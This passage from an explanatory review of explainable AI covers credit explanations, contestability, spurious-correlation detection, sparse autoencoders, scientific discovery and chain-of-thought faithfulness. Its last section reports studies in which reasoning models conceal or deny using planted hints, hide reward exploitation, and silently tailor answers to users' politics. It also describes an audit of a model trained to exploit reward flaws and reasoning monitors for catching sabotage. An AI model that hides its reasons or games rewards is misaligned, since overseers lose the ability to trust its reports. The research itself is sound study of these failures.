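- **The model.** On a dataset about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient on whom they agreed.
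- **The reference data.** Comparing a person with one group instead of the whole population could move almost all the credit from one feature to another.

The choice of reference group can look innocent, as in the case of the refused loan. The bank's formula adds half a point for each unit of savings, so the Shapley value for savings is half the difference between the applicant's savings and the reference group's average. The applicant has savings of 1. If the bank compares them with all applicants, whose average might also be 1, the Shapley value is 0. If it compares them with successful applicants, whose average might be 3, the value is −1. Both values are correct, but only the second shows that low savings were a problem.

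The bank has this freedom even if it acts honestly. Researchers have shown that a dishonest firm can go further and produce harmless-looking explanations for a model that discriminates.

An outside examiner could check the explanations only by running the model on their own inputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups. They concede that such tests may not reveal everything that is legally relevant.

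This argument is a strong objection to letting a firm choose its own explanation and treating the result as neutral evidence, but it is weaker when someone else sets the rules. A regulator could prescribe the method, the settings and the reference group, leaving the firm to choose only the model. The argument also depends on there being an examiner. CK had no way to run the firm's model, and she wanted to know about her own case, which a test of average treatment might not address.

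CK's case supports the worry about incentives. The firm disclosed a score that suggested good credit, but the operator received an assessment that led it to refuse CK. Only litigation revealed the contradiction, and no explanation method was involved.

### Counterfactuals as evidence

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations partly to help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why the proposal is attractive. A firm can easily generate a counterfactual for any model without revealing how the model works, which reduces the conflict with trade secrets. Most people can also understand one, since psychologists find that children learn, between the ages of about five and twelve, to reason about how the past could have gone differently.

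One difficulty is that a single decision can have many counterfactual explanations. Bordt and colleagues used a standard German credit dataset that describes each applicant by 20 features. With a common type of black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated under one model worked under another model that had made the same decision.

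Some counterfactuals are also impossible to act on. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't become three years younger. Others don't account for how features affect one another, so following the advice changes something else as well. A loan applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income may then be scored lower for having spent less time with their current employer.

A counterfactual that nobody can act on may be the best one for challenging a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contestation, which means getting the past decision reviewed. "With one more internship, you would have got an interview" is useful for recourse, but it rests on the assumption that the rejection was fair. An applicant can't act on "If you had been white, you would have got an interview", but it is strong evidence of discrimination.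 The features that help with one purpose tend not to help with the other, so a firm that sends only the smallest change, or only changes a person can make, may leave out what the person needs to contest the decision.

Their main example is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after an algorithm used his personality test results. If a better result would have got him an interview, that supports his complaint, but he also has to show that his bipolar disorder caused the result and did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to show that it did not affect his work. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no case because they lack such reports.

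Discrimination is harder to find when it depends on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman, and would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule this out, someone has to test changes to every combination of the characteristics that the employer is not allowed to use. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative value, there are 7 combinations to test for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. The employer has no incentive to run these tests or to report damaging results.

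Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, instead of leaving the choice to the firm. People would have to guess which ones to test, although a lawyer or a campaign group could help them.

### An error somewhere nearby

Discrimination is only one ground for a challenge. An applicant may simply believe that the bank has misjudged them and that they would have repaid. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine whether three popular methods can show this. They compare two decisions:

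correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x will repay, p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability, and τ is the minimum probability the bank has chosen to require. The data the bank holds, which may contain mistakes, is x̃. A refusal is wrong if p(x) is at least τ. This definition uses the bank's own standard, so it leaves open whether that standard is fair.

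An explanation alone can't reveal an error, because it describes the model and not the truth. The applicant has to combine it with a belief about what a good decision looks like. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three such beliefs and assume, generously, that they are correct:

- Very similar applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual can show that the model violates this.
- If a feature is favourable, having more of it should never reduce the estimated chance of repayment. A negative weight in LIME can show a violation.
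- Certain facts are sufficient for a decision. A method called Anchors can show a conflict, because it finds conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes for nearby inputs.

They prove that each conflict implies a mistake somewhere near the applicant, but not necessarily in the applicant's own case. In the proof for counterfactuals, the applicant and the hypothetical person in the counterfactual should get the same decision, but the model gives them different ones. One of the decisions must therefore be wrong, but nothing shows which.

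An example confirms that it can be the other one. Suppose the bank uses a single feature x between 0 and 1, requires a probability of 0.5, and has a bad model:

p(x) = x

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank would approve a very similar person whose true chance is 0.26, because the model's estimate would be 0.52. The applicant therefore has reason to complain of inconsistency, but the bank should refuse both people. The model's mistake is that it would approve the hypothetical person.

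For LIME, the theorem assumes that the features vary independently in the neighbourhood and that LIME's line fits well. Suppose increasing feature k should never lower the estimate, but LIME gives it a negative weight wₖ. If the model were accurate throughout the neighbourhood, its estimates would never fall as xₖ rises. Among functions that never fall, the closest to a falling line is a flat one, and the average squared gap between the two is the variance of wₖxₖ. If LIME's average squared error is smaller than that variance, the model must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. But this inaccuracy may not change any decision. At x = 0.6 in the example, the model estimates 0.8 instead of 0.6, and its estimate falls as x rises. It still makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of that point.

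The argument about sufficient facts has an exception. If the applicant meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval, and the bank's data are right, the refusal must be wrong. But the applicant can prove this with only the rule and the refusal letter, without the output of Anchors.

Explanations can still be useful for a challenge despite this result. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a person a safer borrower. The tree was a poor model, with an accuracy of 68% on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks. This counterfactual might lead a regulator to look at it more closely. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A strange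 counterfactual could be enough to start a review, and the theorems show only that it isn't enough to overturn the decision.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the data, such as a court judgment that was actually against someone else with the same name. If the bank trusts its model, and the model approves the applicant once the data are correct, the bank has to accept that the refusal was wrong. To use such a mistake as evidence, people need to see the data about them, which the CJEU confirmed is their right, and to find out what the model would do with different data.

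The second is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank could have used any of 100 models, with no reason to prefer one over another, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. At least 30% of the models are wrong about this person, since 70 are wrong if approval is correct and 30 are wrong if refusal is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the probability that the decision is wrong, but it applies to the procedure for choosing a model, before anyone knows the outcome. If refusal is correct, the model that refused this applicant made no mistake. The applicant can fairly say that the result depended on an arbitrary choice, which may be a good reason for a person to reconsider it. But few applicants could say this if equally good models disagree about decisions as rarely as those that Brunet and colleagues compared.

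Third, a person can challenge a decision with information that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, for example, the student can produce early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information never makes an ideal predictor less accurate on average. Their proof applies when the decision threshold is one half, which means that a wrong refusal counts as much as a wrong approval, but a cautious lender will usually require a higher probability of repayment. The more serious obstacle is that the lender has no model that includes the new information, so someone has to judge how much it matters.

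Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three. The right to express a point of view supports submitting new evidence, and under the preamble organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Neither the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment nor the SCHUFA case went that far on disagreement between models.

Like Huang and Grote, they recommend letting people query the model, but this brings back the problem of trade secrets. An applicant who could try five or six combinations of income and savings would learn most of the bank's loan formula. Each answer would reveal less about a larger model, but customers could pool their results. The CJEU's procedure offers a way around this, because a regulator or court that can demand the firm's secrets could also run the applicant's queries and pass on only the answers.

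## Do explanations help developers and scientists?

Developers and scientists can test an explanation by running the model thousands of times, changing its inputs and retraining it. This gives them a much better chance of finding out whether the explanation is right than people who receive a decision, who usually get one explanation and have no way to check it. Many developers and scientists say explanations help, but few have measured the benefit.

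### What researchers publish and what users report

The two surveys by Moshkovitz and colleagues come from a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper argues that researchers keep inventing explanation methods before anyone has agreed what they should achieve or how to test them. Srinivas (2026) writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the paper began with a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explainable AI. Srinivas and several co-authors organised the workshop and were surprised by how few papers about applications they received.

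To survey the papers, the researchers searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the papers that were mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability, and only 11% included a user study, although 56% reported tests of faithfulness.

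The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Mistakes most affect the estimates for rare answers. If the model was wrong about 12% of papers and had missed a user study in each of them, the true share of papers with user studies would be 23%. Even then, papers that propose methods would far outnumber papers that test them on people.

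Other answers fit the argument less well. About 76% of the papers claimed to show a practical effect, such as finding a fault in a model or improving its performance. Some of these claims may be exaggerated, but the figure doesn't support the complaint that researchers ignore applications. Half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations, the position paper's main target.

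In the second survey, 34 people who had used post-hoc methods described a recent project. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 26 (76.5%) said explanations had helped at least moderately. Eighteen chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

The most common way to check an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge, which tests whether the explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. Eight people had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and five of them assumed they were because they matched expectations.

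These answers don't contradict each other, because someone can benefit from a tool without being able to measure the benefit. But more than half of the respondents had wanted to increase trust, and a false explanation can also increase trust. The sample is narrow, with 24 academics and only six people from industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

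Some researchers may think that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on and should be discarded in favour of others. In the position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about the present ones. Other researchers may prefer quick experiments that help practitioners now. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that these can be useful, but expect agreed principles to save more effort in the long run.

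A more serious objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error before the theory came. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see they were making progress because their models improved on shared benchmarks. Explainable AI has no such measure. Srinivas is "not sure" whether explanation methods let people do anything new that would be hard without them.

Finding faults in models could provide a measure. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether an explanation reveals it.

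### Faults that nobody suspects

Early demonstrations were encouraging. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. Heat maps drew attention to the tag.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large improvement, but snow is easy to see, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without any explanation.

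Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in cases where developers don't know which spurious correlation to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

The researchers planted a false cue in the training images of one class. For instance, in a set of hand X-rays for estimating age, they added the tag "MGH" to every image of a child before puberty. Their other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To find out whether a network relied on a cue, they took images that lacked it and that the network had placed in other classes, added the cue, and calculated

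reliance = share of these images that the network now places in the cue's class

They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared each network's heat maps for tagged images with a map that highlighted only the tag, which is the right explanation for a faulty network. The table gives the similarity on the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical. The first number in each pair is for the faulty network and the second for the normal one.

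| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for faulty networks and for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map looked slightly more like a tag-only map when the network was normal than when it was faulty. The tag's sharp edges may partly explain this, since edges can appear in gradient maps even if a network's weights are random. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have only weak evidence of a fault. With the blurred background, every method did poorly at revealing the fault.

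The researchers also compared the two networks' maps for images without the tag, which might be the only images an unsuspecting developer looks at. For three of the methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. By their own rule of thumb, scores this low mean the maps looked rather different, but a developer wouldn't notice the difference without a normal network for comparison. The chest X-ray studies also found that separately trained networks can give different maps when neither has a planted fault.

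There is a simpler reason for the failure, which is that a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Success therefore depends partly on which images the developer inspects. If a cue appears in a share s of the images, the chance that a random sample of n images includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a cue appears in one image out of five, ten randomly chosen images have an 89% chance of including at least one with the cue. That chance falls to about 10% if the cue appears in one image out of a hundred, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 images. The developer then still has to notice the cue and recognise it as a problem.

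Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "striped". It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but only when the researchers asked about those concepts. It was poor at detecting reliance on the blur even when they asked about it. Influence functions, which find the training images that most affected a prediction, returned more tagged images when a network was faulty. This helps only if the developer starts from a tagged image and knows that the tag matters.

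The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
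|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is somewhat too harsh, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 ("probably") to 3 ("not sure") and left the rating of the normal model at 4. A developer whose rating drops that much may investigate further. The training images were less useful, since people who saw them gave both models a 3.

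Developers who already suspect a false cue can test for it more effectively by adding the cue to some images and checking whether the labels change than by using any of these explanations. The researchers identified the faulty networks this way, and the test works for blur as well as for tags. Developers therefore need explanations most when they suspect nothing, which is when the explanations did worst in this study.

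Explanations can still suggest what to test. Nobody seems to have suspected that the newsgroup classifier used "Posting" or that the face-recognition networks used neckties until an explanation pointed to it. But researchers publish the faults they find, so published successes don't show how many faults the same methods missed.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the way Adebayo and colleagues measured success. It proposes a score for directly comparing different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that explanations often contain information about the cue that people can't see. If so, software that compares many explanations might detect faults that a person would miss by looking at them one at a time.

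### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder seems well suited to finding unsuspected faults, because nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Let x be the activity of one layer of a language model, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A common version of the autoencoder calculates

f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

and training adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term makes x̂ a good copy of x. The second keeps most entries of f at 0 for any given text. To label an entry, researchers read the texts that make it largest.

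The labels look like explanations, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has precisely defined what counts as a concept. The developer must also choose λ and the autoencoder's design, and no theory connects these choices to how well the result explains the model.

In 2025, two groups compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods detect a given concept in a text and how well they steer a model to write about it. Sparse autoencoders, which steer a model by changing its internal activity, were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the most effective way to steer. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the model's average internal activity on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it.

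Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in x fitted to labelled examples, detected users with harmful intentions better than a small set of autoencoder features did, especially on new kinds of prompt. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

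These results make sense when researchers already know what they are looking for. A probe can use everything in x, while a detector built from a few autoencoder features can't use whatever those features leave out, including the copying error x − x̂. The autoencoder is also trained without information about which distinction matters for the task.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they have little bearing on discovering unknown concepts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) disputes part of the evidence. It found that some features respond to a concept in the input but hardly affect the output, and that leaving those features out made steering work two to three times better.

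An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. The successful teams had several tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

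Moshkovitz and colleagues still cited the weak steering results in 2026 as an example of explanations that don't lead to useful action. One of the original reasons for using sparse autoencoders, that single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, has also become less certain. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds widely, researchers could often label neurons directly and avoid the copying error. They would still have to show that the labels reveal faults that a probe or a search of the training data would miss.

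### Hypotheses for scientists

A scientist may care less about the model than about what it has learned. Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that the ultimate aim of explainable AI in science is to understand natural phenomena, and that explaining a model is only a step towards this.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use the history of scurvy to show why prediction alone isn't enough. An eighteenth-century trial showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy began to issue them in 1797. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective, and so did replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Only the discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. This is a good reply to the suggestion by Afroogh and colleagues that people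 can rely on AI as they rely on medicines that nobody fully understands, because even when tests show that a treatment works, nobody knows which changes will stop it working without an explanation of how it works.

An explanation can show what a model has learned without showing how the model works. For example, particle physicists statistically removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data. The network's performance collapsed, so it must have relied on that information, but the experiment did not show how the network stored it.

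A finding like this can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but many stories may fit the same heat map or list of scores. Boge and Mosig therefore require the hypothesis to make a prediction that its rivals don't, which researchers can check with evidence beyond the model's own data. They measure how well a hypothesis h explains a new finding e with

power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

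The result is 1 if h explains the finding perfectly, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if h would perfectly explain the absence of the finding. A test is decisive when h explains the finding and the rival explains its absence.

Their best example comes from drug research. Some drugs work by acting on two proteins at once, and chemists want to know which structures make this possible. For *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features* (2021), Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath collected 52 compounds that act on both monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the A2a adenosine receptor. They trained a model to distinguish these from 5,498 compounds with recorded activity on only one of the two. The model's inputs were yes-or-no features indicating which small groups of atoms a compound contained. Its balanced accuracy,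 the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.95.

To find out what the model relied on, the researchers calculated exact Shapley values. They took the five features with the highest values for each dual-target compound that the model had classified correctly, then kept the ten that recurred most often. When they marked these on drawings of the molecules, the separate groups of atoms together formed the outline of caffeine in many compounds.

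This suggests the hypothesis that a caffeine structure helps a compound act on both proteins. A rival hypothesis is that the pattern is an accident of this collection. Suppose a chemist thinks the two equally likely and tests a new group of caffeine compounds. The chance that many of them will act on both proteins is 90% if the caffeine hypothesis is right and 5% if the rival is right. A positive result would raise the probability of the caffeine hypothesis from 50% to about 95%, and a negative result would lower it to about 10%. The caffeine hypothesis therefore has a power of about 0.82 to explain a positive result, while the rival has a power of about 0.89 to explain a negative one.

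Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature instead of running such an experiment, and found an earlier study in which caffeine derivatives acted on both proteins. Boge and Mosig accept this as independent confirmation and say that the compounds in that study were clearly distinct from those in the model's data. Feldmann and colleagues don't say this. They took their data from ChEMBL, a database of published measurements, so the data could have included the earlier study's compounds. If it did, the search confirmed only that the model had learned from them.

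Caffeine appeared in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds, but also in 135 of the 5,498 others, and the model classified nearly all of those 135 as dual-target. Many of these apparent errors may be correct predictions for compounds that nobody had tested on the second protein. Feldmann and colleagues found records of weak activity on that protein for 17 of them. Laboratory tests of the rest would be a stronger test of the caffeine hypothesis. If it is right, many more of the 135 should act on both proteins.

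The discovery may not have needed an explanation method. Caffeine was about 21 times as common among the dual-target compounds as among the others, so a chemist might have noticed the same pattern by counting how often each group of atoms occurred in the two classes. As with sparse autoencoders, the explanation should be compared with the simplest alternative, but Feldmann and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

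Boge and Mosig describe two studies of tumours that fall short of their standard. In one, researchers stained tissue samples to check whether a heat map had marked the cancerous areas. The result supported the heat map, but the researchers learned about the model and nothing new about cancer. In the other, heat maps for one type of tumour highlighted mucus-rich tissue. Researchers already knew of that connection, so the explanation provided no new prediction.

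Wong, Zheng and colleagues went further than the caffeine study by running the experiments themselves. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, they used explanations to identify parts of molecules that seemed to account for a model's predictions of antibiotic activity. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* more often belonged to the structural classes the explanations had suggested. One class worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice.

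This is much better evidence, because the compounds could have failed the test. But the study doesn't show that explanations are necessary for finding antibiotics. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts it with the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a black-box model. The explanations gave chemists a class of related molecules to explore, whereas predictions alone would have given them individual compounds. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to test hypotheses from explanations alongside hypotheses from chemists or simple counts, and report failures as well as successes.

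## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Users can ask a language model to explain its answer. This self-explanation may be reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or a justification it gives afterward.

Methods such as SHAP and LIME calculate their scores by running the model on altered inputs, whereas a language model explains its own answer by generating text as it would for any other request. Much of the text it learned from consists of people giving sensible reasons for things. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer, so it can be plausible without being faithful.

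Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as showing how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they plant one and see whether the model reports it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The result is

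mention rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the mention rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Some switches may be accidental. If the model changes its answer to 12 questions when asked them again, and each question has four options, about 4 of those changes will be to the hinted answer by chance. The hint then caused only about 36 switches, and the mention rate is closer to 28%.

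The first large result came from Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they used a collection of difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Hard and biased the models in several ways, for instance with an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a bias changes the answer and the reasoning gives no sign of it, the question must also affect the answer in some way that bypasses the written steps.

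Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, which might have made the text more faithful. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint:

- a user's or expert's opinion
- an earlier answer, with which the model might try to be consistent
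- a visual pattern that marks the correct option
- the answer hidden in data attached to the question
- the code that will grade the answer
- a message offering the answer through unauthorised access

Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and found that their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

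Sometimes the reasoning is false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint in the question to answer it but wrote that they saw no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as "Is A longer than B?" and "Is B longer than A?", and supports it with a different argument each time.

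### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that gave someone's opinion 53.9% of the time.

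These rates are generally higher than those for the two earlier models, but they depend on how mentions are identified. When Young applied three automated methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer learns much less. Young infers that the models suppress the information, but final answers may omit it simply because they are shorter.

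Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a more realistic influence. A user might ask about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, while the user's profile or browsing history reveals their politics. The model may then tailor its answer to those politics. The researchers counted the reasoning as open only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than asking for a mention of the cue. They calculated

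hidden influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the user's politics, and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning for 40% of those answers, then the influence is hidden in 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6).

All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary spelled it out. They also stated it less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model, when the same text came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the tool-related difference. AI agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put every hint in the user's message probably make agents' reasoning look more open than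 it is.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. Reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may still correctly report other things that affected the answer.

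In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the texts that had failed the hint test, and the highest rate was 72%.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a reasoning text. Then

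direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. Suppose the probability is 10% at first. It rises to 40% if the researchers add the hint but keep the old reasoning, and to 35% if they leave out the hint but insert the new reasoning. The direct effect is 30 points and the indirect effect 25. For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every combination of the three smaller models and three tasks they tested, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the text was not just a story added to a finished answer.

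This is a good reply to the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't make the omission harmless. Suppose a judge takes a bribe, writes an opinion citing precedents chosen to fit the bribe, and then follows the opinion. The opinion does lead to the verdict, but a reader who takes the precedents as the reason for it is still badly misled. An omission is harmless if the reader has no use for what is missing, but a reader of the hint test's output needs to know about the professor.

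Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many reasoning texts for each question and found that, for one model, the chance of at least one text mentioning the professor reached nearly 90% after 16 attempts. They take this as evidence that a single text lacks room for everything. But a 13% chance of a mention on each attempt would produce the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user also normally sees only one text. In Anthropic's study, reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge of mentions had a precision of only 36%, although they got similar results from a stricter set of cases.

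A high mention rate isn't proof of faithfulness either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them mention hints more often. For one model, the rate rose from 47% to 54%, but its use of the hints barely changed. The paper warns that altering a model this way could make it mention hints that played no part in its answer.

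### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can use a clue such as "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the non-profit AI evaluator METR (2025) therefore used clues that the models had to work out. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and could not guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

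METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models, two versions of Claude and one of Qwen, could not work out the clue without writing out their reasoning. The reasoning plausibly hid what the model had done in only three of those runs. METR argues that this is the important case for safety, because planning something like sabotage is also too complicated to do without writing.

The result depends on a relaxed standard, under which reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In METR's illustration, a model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. This passes because the steps are visible, even though the model invented the account of where they came from. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The relaxed standard suits a developer who wants to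 catch a model misbehaving, but it is too weak for a person who wants to know what a decision about them was based on.

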